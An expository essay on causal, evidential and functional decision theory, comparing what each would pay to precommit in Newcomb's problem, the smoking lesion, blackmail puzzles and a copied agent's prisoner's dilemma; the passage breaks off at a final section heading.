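# Precommitment and the agreement between causal, evidential and functional decision theory

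## What are the three theories, and what does it mean to bind oneself?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose when it is uncertain what will follow. Philosophers have long argued over two rules. Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), it should choose the act with the highest expected utility conditional on the act being performed. Under a newer rival, functional decision theory (FDT), the agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its own decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs, including in a predictor's model of the agent.

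The three theories agree on most choices, such as whether to carry an umbrella. They disagree when somebody has already predicted the choice. Much of this disagreement disappears if the agent can bind itself early enough. To bind oneself, or precommit, is to fix a later act irrevocably, so that no decision is left to make when the time comes.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard test case, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published the first discussion of it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already examined the agent and forecast the choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty otherwise. Its forecasts are correct for 99% of one-boxers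 and 99% of two-boxers, and the contents of the boxes will not change before the agent chooses.

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Whichever column the agent is really in, two-boxing pays $1,000 more. Yet most one-boxers leave with a million and most two-boxers leave with a thousand. (The agent cares only about the money, and every extra dollar counts the same.)

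### One formula, three readings

All three theories rank acts by expected utility, an average of the utilities of the possible outcomes in which each outcome counts in proportion to its probability. The literature has no settled way of writing this down. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, puts part of the blame for the long stalemate on authors who use different notations and leave key terms undefined. For comparing the theories, though, a single formula with one slot left open does the job, and Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, the paper that sets out FDT, use one of this kind:

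EU(a) = Σ P(o if a) × U(o)

Here a is an act, the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, and U(o) is the utility of an outcome. The whole dispute is about "if". (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* frames it in the same way.) Write x for whatever the agent has observed so far, and F for its decision procedure, thought of as a function that takes observations in and gives an act out. Then:

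- EDT: P(o if a) = P(o | a, x)
- CDT: P(o if a) = P(o | do(a), x)
- FDT: P(o if a) = P(o | do(F(x) = a))

The bar denotes ordinary conditional probability. The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation. do(a) sets the act to a from outside, recalculates everything causally downstream of the act, and leaves everything else unchanged. Conditioning on a is different, because learning that one has done a can also change one's beliefs about the past. If the act correlates only with things it causes, the three probabilities are equal and the three theories give the same recommendations. This condition fails when there is a predictor, because the prediction correlates with the act but is not caused by it.

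An evidential agent takes one box. Given that it one-boxes, the opaque box is 99% likely to be full, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Given that it two-boxes, the box is 99% likely to be empty, so two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. Neal (2026) calculates in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that EDT favours one-boxing whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

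Neal also points out that the 99% has to be the agent's own probability, given everything it knows about itself. In one story he discusses, the contestant is a graduate student in philosophy. The predictor asked her only whether she was one, and she knows that such students nearly always two-box. She can therefore work out before choosing that the opaque box is empty, and an evidential agent in her position has no reason to one-box either.

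A causal agent takes both boxes. Its act cannot change the prediction, so do(a) leaves the probability p of a full box unchanged. One-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so two-boxing is better for every p. Neal defends CDT but argues that almost perfect prediction would require the predictor to simulate the agent's thoughts. He concludes that if simulated thinkers are conscious, the agent cannot tell whether it is the original or the simulation, and even a causal agent then has reason to one-box. The standard problem specifies the predictor's accuracy but not its method, and on the usual reading CDT recommends two-boxing.

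A functional agent takes one box, on the same figures as the evidential agent: $990,000 against $11,000. Like a causal agent, it intervenes, but on the output of F instead of on the movement of its own hand. The predictor's forecast rests on a model of F, so in the functional agent's calculation, changing F's output also changes the forecast. Pearl gave an account of how to work out from data and experiments what causes what. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has given a similar account of how to work out what depends on the output of a decision procedure. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) describes this as a real gap in the theory, since a functional agent needs to know what depends on that output. The answer seems obvious enough in Newcomb's problem, but it won't always be.

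EDT and FDT agree here but they are not the same theory, and the smoking lesion problem pulls them apart. In that imaginary world smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer. A plain evidential agent refrains from smoking, because smoking would be bad news about the lesion. Causal and functional agents smoke: smoking doesn't cause the cancer, and a lesion contains no model of anybody's decision procedure. (Some refined versions of EDT smoke in this case and two-box in Newcomb's problem. "EDT" without qualification means the plain version.)

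### Policies, and what "updateless" means

The formulas so far rank single acts, but an agent can also rank policies, which are rules that assign an act to each thing the agent might observe. In the standard problem, the agent sees nothing that bears on the opaque box before it chooses, so its policy is equivalent to a single act. Policies and acts differ in the transparent Newcomb problem, where both boxes are transparent and the agent can see whether the million is there. The predictor supplies the million if it forecasts that the agent, on seeing a full box, would leave the $1,000 behind. Since there are two possible observations and two possible acts, there are four policies.

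A theory is updateless if it has the agent pick the best policy by its prior beliefs and then follow that policy, whatever it observes. Before the agent looks, the policy "leave the $1,000 if the million is there, take it otherwise" has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. The policy "take everything regardless" has an expected value of $11,000. An updateless agent therefore leaves the $1,000 even when it sees the million. Ordinary EDT and CDT agents update on what they see before choosing, so they take everything, because they already know the million is there. FDT in its usual form is updateless, since its formula uses x only as the input to F and never conditions on x as something the agent has learned.

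MacDermott and colleagues show that making a theory updateless takes two changes. The agent must evaluate its decision rule instead of its act, and it must stop conditioning on its observations. Neither change is specific to FDT. Making both changes to CDT produces an updateless CDT that one-boxes in both the opaque and the transparent problem, because the agent's decision rule causes the prediction even though its act does not. Updateless CDT still differs from FDT in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. In this game, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Updateless CDT defects because the agent's rule does not physically cause the copy's rule, while FDT cooperates.

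So causal reasoning does not rule out one-boxing when the agent's choice can affect the prediction. A choice made in front of the boxes can't, because the prediction has already been made, but an earlier act of binding oneself to one-box might.

### What counts as binding

Debate over what binding does for a theory grew partly out of puzzles about infinitely many decisions. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) argued in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* that a rational agent facing such puzzles can escape a guaranteed loss if it can bind itself. The more familiar example of binding is Ulysses, who ordered his sailors to tie him to the mast because he expected the Sirens' song to overpower his judgement. This example is slightly misleading because the agent in Newcomb's problem wants money just as much after the prediction as before it, and has no temptation or failure of nerve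 to guard against. If it binds itself, it does so because the predictor responds to what it is going to do.

An agent that merely intends to one-box has not bound itself, because it still has to decide when it gets to the boxes, and a causal agent will then take both. Burgess (2012), in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, compares Newcomb's problem with the toxin puzzle, in which a billionaire offers someone a fortune for intending, at midnight, to drink an unpleasant but harmless toxin the next afternoon. He pays for the intention alone, before the afternoon comes. The person has an excellent reason to form the intention but, once the money is in the bank, no reason to drink. According to Burgess, both problems show that a reason to intend something need not be a reason to do it.

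Promising leaves the same gap. In Derek Parfit's hitchhiker problem, a driver will carry a stranded traveller out of the desert only if she believes that he will pay her $1,000 in town, where she has no way to collect it. The traveller can promise to pay, but once in town he can still choose not to, and his promise affects that choice only as much as he cares about keeping promises. Public announcements also leave the choice open. A smoker who tells all her friends that she has quit can still smoke, although a relapse would now be embarrassing.

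Dispositions are harder to classify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a compromise on which a rational person prepares for Newcomb's problem by cultivating a disposition to one-box. The disposition leads to the prediction of one-boxing and later to the act itself, which the person still performs freely. A causal decision theorist can then call the cultivation rational and the one-boxing irrational. Under the definition used here, cultivating the disposition is preparation rather than binding, because the person still has a free choice at the end. If the disposition became so strong that it left no choice, it would be binding.

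In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) distinguishes two things people might mean when they say an agent can bind itself. The first is that it has extra willpower, so it invariably carries out the plans it makes. The second is that it has extra options. If the agent's future is represented as a branching tree with a decision at every fork, the power to bind itself adds to each fork one new act for every complete plan the agent could follow from there. Each new act leads straight to the outcome that following the plan would have produced. Meacham calls the enlarged tree the "binding closure" of the original. He also allows for partial binding, where the new act only removes some later branches. For example, an agent could commit itself to one-boxing if it ever meets a Newcomb predictor, and leave its other choices open.

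Only the extra-option reading makes sense of the claim that binding helps. Suppose a causal agent has perfect willpower but no extra options. If it plans to two-box, its willpower changes nothing. If it plans to one-box and follows through, it does what CDT forbids once it is in front of the boxes, so it is no longer a causal agent. Willpower therefore never makes an agent richer if it follows CDT throughout. The same argument applies to any other theory and any plan that the theory would reject when the time comes. With an extra option, the agent never has to go against its theory. It evaluates "bind myself to one-boxing" like any other act when that act is available, and it faces no later choice where CDT could recommend something else.

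Meacham notes that one could also describe an iron will as an act of deciding that leads directly to the outcome. That seems right and harmless. It makes no difference whether what binds the agent is in the outside world or in the agent's own mind, as long as the agent has no decision left to make.

### Early and late binding

People often say that the agent should bind itself "before the prediction", which could mean before the predictor gets its information, before it makes its forecast, or before it acts on the forecast by filling the box or leaving it empty. These three events happen at separate times in Neal's version of the problem. Participants first spend a while in an examination room. After they leave, the predictor makes its forecast from the examination and perhaps from their history. It then sets up the boxes before the participants go into a second room to deliberate.

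Suppose that the predictor examines the agent on Monday, makes its forecast on Tuesday and fills the boxes on Wednesday, and that the agent chooses on Thursday. If the agent binds itself to one-boxing on Sunday, it can affect what the examination finds, and therefore the forecast and the money. If it waits until Tuesday morning, it cannot affect any of these, because the predictor already has all the information it will use, even though it has not yet made a forecast or filled the opaque box. Early binding is therefore defined as binding before the predictor obtains the information on which its prediction rests, and late binding as binding after that, whether or not the predictor has yet acted. All three theories favour early binding to one-boxing, but they disagree about late binding.

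Neal puts the boundary at the filling of the boxes, because deliberation before then might causally influence the prediction. It might while the predictor is still observing the agent, but once the examination is over and no further information will reach the predictor, deliberation can't affect the contents of the box, even if the box hasn't been filled yet.

An agent also can't determine from seeing the boxes whether it would be binding itself early or late. In the puzzle from Bostrom's *The Meta-Newcomb Problem* (2001), the predictor has either already made its move or will fill the opaque box after seeing which box the agent takes. If the predictor is waiting, the information it uses is the choice itself, so binding is still early one second before the agent reaches out its hand.

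Binding early can affect whether the million is in the box only if it also changes the predictor's information. Neal describes predictors that sort people into categories, for example by education or blood pressure, and forecast whatever most people in the category have done. An agent that binds itself the night before such an examination is early by the definition, but its blood pressure stays the same, and so does the forecast. The standard problem doesn't specify whether binding changes the predictor's information, but a predictor that is right 99% of the time both about people who have bound themselves and about those who haven't must be detecting the binding somehow.

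## What do the theories advise before the predictor has learned anything?

Suppose that on Sunday, the day before the predictor's examination, the agent can buy a device that will make it take only the opaque box on Thursday, whatever it thinks by then. The examination will reveal the device, and the predictor is right about 99% of people who carry one and 99% of people who don't. How much should the agent pay for the device?

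An agent with the device expects 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. A causal agent without it knows that it will take both boxes on Thursday and that the predictor will almost certainly have foreseen this, so it expects only $11,000. The difference is $979,000, so a causal agent should buy the device at any price below that. At exactly $979,000, it would gain $21,000 in ninety-nine cases out of a hundred and lose $979,000 in the other, for an average of $11,000, the same as it expects without the device.

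This is ordinary causal reasoning, because buying the device causes the predictor to forecast one-boxing and therefore to fill the box. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, a paper on a forerunner of FDT, Yudkowsky (2010) compares such a resolution to pressing a button that locks in the choice before the predictor moves. He says all decision theories agree on pressing it, though a causal agent will later wish it could have the other box as well.

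Evidential and functional agents would accept the device as a gift but wouldn't pay for it. They will take one box on Thursday anyway, so they expect $990,000 with or without it.

The device is worth t × $979,000 to any agent that thinks it will take both boxes with probability t when left free. For a causal agent t is 1, and for an ordinary evidential or functional agent t is 0. A person who accepts EDT but suspects a 5% chance that she will take both boxes at the last moment should pay up to $48,950. Yudkowsky and Soares note, however, that an evidential agent already certain it will two-box can't evaluate one-boxing, because it can't condition on an event it gives probability zero. It therefore two-boxes, and needs the device as much as a causal agent does.

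On Sunday, the theories agree on the value of being a one-boxer. They disagree on how much the device is worth because agents who follow different theories expect to make different choices on Thursday without it.

A causal agent benefits from the device even if the predictor is much less accurate than 99%. If the predictor is right with probability r about everyone, the device is worth (2r − 1) × $1,000,000 − $1,000 to the agent, which is positive whenever r is above 50.05%. Neal found the same threshold for an evidential agent choosing in front of the boxes. The thresholds match because the causal agent on Sunday compares the same two expected values that the evidential agent compares on Thursday.

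The three theories agree here because their formulas give equal probabilities when an act correlates only with things it causes. Buying the device early meets this condition. Buyers find the box full more often than non-buyers, but only because the purchase puts something in place that is then detected in the examination. The probability of a full box is 99% whether we condition on the purchase, intervene on it, or intervene on the procedure that decides on it. The agreement can therefore fail if the decision to bind correlates with something that was already there on Sunday.

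### Burgess's two stages

Someone who favours two-boxing can still recommend committing early to one-boxing. Burgess (2004), in *The Newcomb Problem*, argues that the evidence supports two-boxing without qualification, but he tells the agent to commit to one-boxing if it still can.

Burgess reconciles the two by dividing the problem into stages. Until the predictor has gained the information it will use, the agent can still influence whether the million goes into the box, and it needs to commit itself to one-boxing to make this as likely as possible. Once the predictor has the information, he recommends two-boxing. The same boundary separates early from late binding.

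Burgess treats Newcomb's problem as a common-cause problem, in which the choice and the prediction are correlated because they share a cause. One-boxers defend their choice in front of the boxes by comparing an expected payoff of $990,000 for one-boxing with $11,000 for two-boxing. Burgess replies that each figure relies on evidence the agent would have only if it performed that act, and this evidence is hypothetical while the agent is still deliberating. On the evidence the agent actually has, the probability that the box is full is the same for both acts, so two-boxing has an expected payoff $1,000 higher.

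An evidential decision theorist will reject this restriction, since EDT evaluates an act by taking account of what it would reveal. But that disagreement concerns only the later stage. On Sunday the agent can compare $990,000 with $11,000 without relying on this kind of hypothetical evidence, because committing changes what the predictor will find.

### When an evidential agent needs binding too

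If both boxes are transparent, evidential agents need to bind themselves just as much as causal agents do, though the standard problem suggests that only causal agents need to.

An evidential agent that sees the million takes both boxes, as a causal agent does. MacDermott and colleagues explain this with causal graphs, in which observing the prediction blocks the path through which the act would otherwise provide evidence about the money. The predictor expects both agents to take both boxes and usually leaves out the million, so each agent averages $11,000.

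The best binding commits the agent to the policy an updateless agent would follow, which is to leave the $1,000 only if the million is there. That policy has an expected value of $990,010, so binding is worth $979,010 to a causal or an evidential agent. Forcing the agent to leave the $1,000 whatever it saw would be worth $10 less, because the agent would get nothing instead of $1,000 after a mistaken forecast.

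Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an evidential agent would also pay for a blindfold. If it arranges on Sunday to choose without looking, it faces the opaque problem again, where it one-boxes without being bound and expects $990,000. The blindfold is therefore worth $979,000 to it. It is worth nothing to a causal agent, which would take both boxes whether or not it could see. A functional agent needs neither the blindfold nor the binding, because it leaves the $1,000 even when it can see the million.

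Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, devised a problem in which the evidential agent is the only one of the three that needs binding. In Evidential Blackmail, a wealthy AI trades on the stock market. It has heard rumours about the chief executive of a company it has invested in, and it thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who is known for honesty gets hold of the AI's source code, which lets her predict its behaviour perfectly. She also finds out whether there is going to be a scandal. She then sends the AI a message asking for $100 million, but only if one of these is true:

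- there is no scandal, and she predicts that the AI will pay on receiving the message; or
- there is a scandal, and she predicts that the AI will refuse.

The message explains all this without revealing which of the two is true.

An evidential agent that receives the message pays. Given that it has the message and pays, there is no scandal, and it loses $100 million. Given that it has the message and refuses, there is a scandal, and it loses $150 million. But paying doesn't prevent scandals. It only affects which messages the agent gets, as a comparison of the two policies makes clear:

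| Policy | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | Message arrives, agent pays $100 million | No message, agent loses $150 million | $100.2 million |
| Refuse if asked | No message, agent loses nothing | Message arrives, agent loses $150 million | $0.6 million |

The agent with a policy of paying hands over $100 million nearly every time, and it suffers as many scandals as the agent that refuses.

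Before the researcher has the source code, an evidential agent can see this. No message has arrived, so deciding to bind itself to refusing gives it no evidence about the scandal, whose probability stays at 0.4% either way. Binding is worth $99.6 million, the difference between the two expected losses. It becomes more valuable as the scandal becomes less likely, because the researcher can then send a paying agent her reassuring message more often. Causal and functional agents refuse without being bound and would pay nothing to be bound.

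### Counterfactual Blackmail

The causal agent does badly in Soares and Fallenstein's companion problem, Counterfactual Blackmail. The researcher has again obtained the AI's source code and can predict it perfectly. This time she has written a computer virus that would crash the market and cost her and the AI at least $150 million each. Once she releases it, the virus lies dormant for a day, and the AI can stop it only by sending her $100 million within that time. She is very averse to risk, so she will release it only if she is quite sure that the AI will pay.

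Paying does prevent the loss in this problem. Once the virus is out, a causal agent loses $100 million if it pays and at least $150 million if it refuses, so it pays. The researcher can tell this from the source code, so she releases the virus. If the agent had been certain to refuse, she would not have released it, and the agent would have lost nothing.

Soares and Fallenstein observe that a causal agent whose source code is about to be stolen would pay to commit itself to refusing blackmail, up to $100 million on their figures. An evidential agent has the same reason to bind itself, since it too would pay the blackmailer once the virus was out. Refusing would then both cause a larger loss and be evidence of one. A functional agent refuses without binding itself, because it treats the researcher's prediction as depending on its own decision procedure. In a variant called Retro Blackmail,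 the researcher already has the original source code when the agent gets its chance to bind itself, and the causal agent turns the chance down.

The theories also agree that refusing isn't always the best policy. In a similar problem from Yudkowsky and Soares, a blackmailer demands $1,000 and threatens $1,000,000 in damage. Suppose she correctly identifies everyone who would pay, but mistakes a refuser for a payer 0.09% of the time. A committed refuser then loses $900 on average and a payer loses $1,000, so a causal or evidential agent gains $100 on average by binding itself to refuse. If her error rate is above 0.1%, refusing loses more on average than paying, so a functional agent pays and none of the three kinds of agent wants to bind itself to refuse.

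For the four problems with their original figures, the most that each agent would pay for the best early binding is:

| Problem | Binding | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb, opaque box | Take one box | $979,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Newcomb, both transparent | Leave the $1,000 if the million is there | $979,010 | $979,010 | $0 |
| Evidential Blackmail | Refuse to pay | $0 | $99.6 million | $0 |
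| Counterfactual Blackmail | Refuse to pay | $100 million | $100 million | $0 |

No agent in the table would pay to avoid the binding in its row. The amounts they would pay to be bound differ a great deal, but where the amount is zero, it is only because the agent would take the recommended action anyway. The pattern extends to other standard cases. A causal agent about to play a prisoner's dilemma against its own copy would bind itself to cooperate before being copied, and causal and evidential agents stranded in Parfit's desert would bind themselves to pay the driver.

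### The smoking lesion

The agreement doesn't extend to every problem where an act is bad news. In the smoking lesion problem, the lesion is already there before the agent can bind itself.

Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and that not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000. People with the lesion get the cancer 99% of the time, and people without it 1% of the time. A causal agent is then offered two contracts. One binds it to one-box in Newcomb's problem and takes effect before the predictor makes its forecast. The other binds it not to smoke and takes effect before the cancer spreads. The agent eagerly signs the Newcomb contract but turns down the smoking contract, which would deprive it of $1,000 worth of enjoyment without changing its chance of cancer. It would pay up to $1,000 to avoid being forced to sign it.

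Yudkowsky makes the same point with chewing gum, partly because readers find it hard to forget that smoking does cause cancer. In his version, a gene causes both throat abscesses and a fondness for gum, while gum gives some protection against the abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89% of chewers and 99% of non-chewers die of an abscess. Among people without it, the figures are 8% and 11%. A causal agent that bound itself to avoid gum would raise its risk of death whether or not it had the gene.

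Yudkowsky uses the contrast to answer a challenge from Nozick, who asked one-boxers what distinguishes Newcomb's problem from cases like these, where it seems clear that one should take the extra benefit. Allan Gibbard and William Harper had argued that the structure is the same. Yudkowsky replies that even a causal agent treats the problems differently if it can bind itself in advance. This establishes a difference, but a causal decision theorist can explain it on the grounds that the prediction is still an effect of what the agent does on Sunday, whereas the lesion never was. That explanation gives the agent no reason to one-box on Thursday.

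What a plain evidential agent will do with the smoking contract is less clear. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, works through a version with a smoking gene. In his population, 75% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have the gene. Cancer strikes 80% of people with the gene and 20% of people without it. Cancer costs 100 units of utility and smoking adds 5. For a plain evidential agent:

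- Smoking means a 65% chance of cancer, for an expected utility of −65 + 5 = −60.
- Not smoking means a 26% chance of cancer, for an expected utility of −26.

The agent therefore doesn't smoke, whereas a causal agent does, because smoking leaves it 5 units better off whatever its genes are.

Since the evidential agent isn't going to smoke anyway, a contract not to smoke takes nothing away from it. Whether it wants the contract depends on what signing would reveal. If the people who turn the contract down mostly have the gene, turning it down is evidence that the agent has the gene too, so it will sign, even if it has to pay. If signing is no more informative than abstaining from smoking, the agent is indifferent. In both cases, it lacks the causal agent's reason to refuse.

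Defenders of EDT reply with the tickle defence, associated with the philosopher Ellery Eells. The lesion makes people smoke by giving them a desire to smoke, and an agent that knows its own mind can notice this desire (the "tickle") before it chooses. It then already has whatever evidence the desire provides about the lesion, so smoking gives it no further evidence. A refined evidential agent therefore smokes, and it rejects the contract for the same reason as a causal agent.

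An agent that knows its own inclinations well enough for the tickle defence to work also has little to learn from its act in Newcomb's problem, and the defence's proponents accept that it leads to two-boxing there. Before the examination, however, binding still changes the forecast, so the refined evidential agent should pay $979,000 for the device, as a causal agent would. The tickle defence thus restores the agreement about smoking and preserves the agreement about early binding to one-box, but the evidential agent can no longer get the million without paying to bind itself.

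Perfect self-knowledge doesn't help an evidential agent with blackmail. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a smaller version of Evidential Blackmail, in which the bad news is a termite infestation and the demand is $1,000. The correlation there between paying and having no termites comes from the blackmailer's rule for sending letters, not from any hidden desire of the agent's.

The lesion problem is a rather weak basis for any conclusion about EDT. For the choice to be informative, the agent must be unaware of its own desires, which Eells thought contrived. Yudkowsky and Soares agree, and add that if everyone in the population were a plain evidential agent, nobody would smoke, so smoking would not correlate with the lesion. The agent must therefore rely on statistics about people who choose differently from it, without realising that they do. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend that philosophers drop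 the problem.

Yudkowsky's Newcomb's Soda is a cleaner example that separates the effect of timing. In a clinical trial, each participant is randomly given one of two sodas. The first causes an unconscious craving for chocolate ice cream, and the second for vanilla. Participants then choose an ice cream. Everyone who drank the first soda will later receive $1,000,000, and anyone who eats vanilla gets an extra $1,000. In earlier trials, 90% of the people who chose each flavour had drunk the soda that causes a craving for it.

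After drinking the soda, an evidential agent picks chocolate ice cream, because it values chocolate at 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000 and vanilla at only 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000. Before drinking, its decision to bind itself can't be evidence about the soda, because nobody has assigned one yet. Committing to vanilla is then worth $501,000 and committing to chocolate $500,000, so the agent would pay up to $1,000 to commit itself to vanilla. Causal and functional agents eat vanilla without any commitment, because the ice cream doesn't affect the soda and the soda contains no model of their reasoning.

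Even a plain evidential agent gives the causal answer if it can commit to a choice before the hidden cause is in place, but in the lesion problem it cannot commit that early.

### What a functional agent would pay for

Every price in the functional agent's column of the table is zero. Topper calls this advantage "costless commitment". A causal agent has to spend resources to reduce its own options. A functional agent facing an accurate predictor regards its decision procedure as equally transparent as a public commitment, so it does what it would have wanted to commit itself to and keeps the money.

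Topper adds that this is a matter of degree, and the zeros do depend on an assumption about the predictor. The device from the beginning of this section was no easier to read than the agent's own thoughts, since the predictor was right 99% of the time with or without it. A signed contract might be easier to read. Suppose that the predictor can verify contracts with certainty, but forecasts people without contracts less well. Anyone who signs a contract to one-box gets $1,000,000 for sure. The most that each agent would then pay for the contract is:

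| Accuracy without a contract | CDT | EDT and FDT |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | $989,000 | $10,000 |
| 70% | $699,000 | $300,000 |
| 50% | $499,000 | $499,000 |

When the predictor is 99% accurate, a functional agent pays for a contract only to remove the remaining 1% risk of a mistaken forecast. At 70%, its decision procedure is a poor substitute for a contract, because the predictor misreads it 30% of the time. At 50%, the forecast is no better than a coin toss. Without a contract, all three agents would then two-box because they have no reason to leave $1,000 behind, and they would all pay the same amount for the contract.

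A game devised by the philosopher Edward McClennen, which Yudkowsky discusses, has no predictor in it at all. Row moves first and Column moves second, and each cell gives Row's payoff followed by Column's:

| | Column plays No-U | Column plays U |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays No-D | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Row plays D | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Column does better by playing U whatever Row does. Row knows this and plays D, so they get 2 each, although both would prefer the top-left outcome, where Row gets 4 and Column gets 3. If Column could commit itself to No-U and prove it to Row, Row would play No-D. Column's payoff would rise from 2 to 3, so the commitment is worth up to 1 unit to Column. In McClennen's illustration, making it reduces Column's payoff by 0.2.

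Column can't get this result with a private resolution. If Row doesn't know about the resolution, Row still plays D, and Column gets 1, its worst outcome, if it keeps the resolution and plays No-U. Yudkowsky suggests that Column should commit to playing No-U only if Row plays No-D. That removes the risk of getting 1, but Row still has to know about the commitment for it to help Column.

Whether a functional Column needs the contract depends on whether Row can work out how Column reasons. If Row can, a functional Column would answer No-D with No-U even without a contract, and Row could rely on that. If Row can check a contract but not Column's reasoning, Row's move doesn't depend on Column's decision procedure, and a functional Column without a contract would play U like any other Column. It should then pay as much for the contract as a causal or evidential Column would.

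## What would a causal decision theorist rewrite itself into?

An agent that could rewrite its own decision procedure could prepare for every problem it expects to meet, whereas a contract to one-box covers only one. Son-of-CDT is the procedure that a causal decision theorist would install, in itself or in a successor, if it could choose any procedure. The name comes from proponents of logical decision theory, the family that includes FDT. If the agent expects to meet predictors or copies of itself, Son-of-CDT differs from CDT, and usually from FDT too.

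### An agent and its copy

Soares and Fallenstein show this with a prisoner's dilemma between two identical agents who cannot communicate. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Events happen in this order:

- t = 1: the agent may rewrite its decision procedure.
- t = 2: a machine copies the agent, including any rewrite.
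- t = 3: each of the two agents may rewrite its own procedure.
- t = 4: the two agents play the game.

At t = 1, a causal agent can predict that if it doesn't rewrite itself, two causal agents will play at t = 4, both will defect, and it will get 1. If it installs a rule of cooperating, the machine will reproduce that rule in the copy, both agents will cooperate, and it will get 2. The rewrite physically causes the copy to cooperate, so CDT recommends it. Randomising wouldn't help, because if both agents cooperate independently with probability p, each expects 1 + p, which is highest when p is 1.

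The copying doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose the copy makes the same move as the agent with probability m. A rule of cooperating is then worth 2m and a rule of defecting is worth 3 − 2m, so cooperating is better whenever m is above 75%. At 90%, cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting is worth 1.2.

Now suppose the agent did nothing at t = 1, perhaps because it didn't know about the copying. At t = 3 there are two causal agents, and neither can affect what the other does. Let p be the probability that the other will cooperate. Installing cooperation is worth 2p, while staying causal and defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1. Staying causal is therefore worth 1 more whatever p is, and the agent would give up as much as 1 unit of payoff to avoid the rewrite. Its counterpart reasons the same way, so both defect and each gets 1. Evidential and functional agents in the same position would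 cooperate at t = 4 without rewriting anything.

Soares and Fallenstein point out that the causal agent has the same preferences at both times. The difference is that it regards the copy's move as a consequence of its choice at t = 1, but not at t = 3.

The rewrite at t = 1 works only if it also controls what happens at t = 3, so a causal agent installs a procedure that governs all its later rewrites as well. If it replaced its rule for playing the game but still used CDT to decide about further rewrites, it would restore defection as soon as it got the chance. Yudkowsky's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* describes the same reversal in Newcomb's problem. Before the predictor arrives, a causal agent might pay $100 for an assistant who will threaten to shoot it unless it leaves the transparent box behind. If it later got an unexpected chance to send the assistant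 away, it would pay another $100 to do so.

### Can the copies tell which of them is the original?

The calculation at t = 1 assumes that the installed rule will lead the original and the copy to make the same move. Suppose instead that the machine stamps the original with the number 1 and the copy with the number 2, and that each can read its own number. At t = 1, the agent could then also install a rule under which number 1 defects and number 2 cooperates.

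| Rewrite at t = 1 | Original gets | Copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| None, so both defect | 1 | 1 |
| Both cooperate | 2 | 2 |
| Original defects, copy cooperates | 3 | 0 |

If the agent at t = 1 cares only about the original, it will install the rule in the last row and sacrifice its copy. If it cares about both equally, or thinks it has an even chance of waking up as either, that rule is worth 1.5 and mutual cooperation is worth 2. In general, if it gives the original's payoff a weight of w and the copy's a weight of 1 − w, the rule in the last row is worth 3w and the reverse rule, which sacrifices the original, is worth 3(1 − w). Mutual cooperation is still worth 2, so it is best when w is between one third and two thirds.

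Soares and Fallenstein specify that each player maximises its own payoff, which leaves open whose payoff matters before there are two players. They also describe the agents as identical. If this means that the agents make identical observations, neither has a number to read, so the rule in the last row is unavailable. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, distinguish exact copies, which have all the same observations as the agent, from "decision-theoretic" copies, which only act as the agent would in the relevant situations. A causal agent that is about to be copied exactly installs cooperation whichever of the two resulting agents it cares about, but one that is about to get a decision-theoretic copy does so only if it cares about both to a similar degree.

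Exact copying can also undermine the result at t = 3. If each agent cares only about its own payoff, it doesn't matter that neither knows which one it is, because defecting pays 1 more in either role. But suppose the agent's goal at t = 1 was to put money in the original's bank account, and the copy inherited that goal. At t = 3, each agent thinks it has a 50% chance of being the copy. Cooperating gives the original 2 more if the agent is the copy and costs the original 1 if it isn't. The average gain is 0.5, so even an unmodified causal agent will cooperate.

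Cooper and colleagues study the same effect in Newcomb's problem, where an agent may wonder whether it is a simulation run by the predictor. If it gives equal credence to being the simulation and being the real agent, one-boxing is worth $499,500 more than two-boxing by CDT's standards. They prove that this approach extends to many other problems. If the behaviour of predictors and copies varies smoothly with the agent's policy, CDT will permit the policy that would have been best in advance, provided the agent has suitable beliefs about which instance it is. In some cases where that behaviour changes abruptly, no reasonable beliefs of this kind achieve this.

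A causal agent with such doubts about its identity would therefore have less reason to rewrite itself. From here on, I assume that the agent knows it is not a simulation and that each copy cares about its own payoff.

### The general rule

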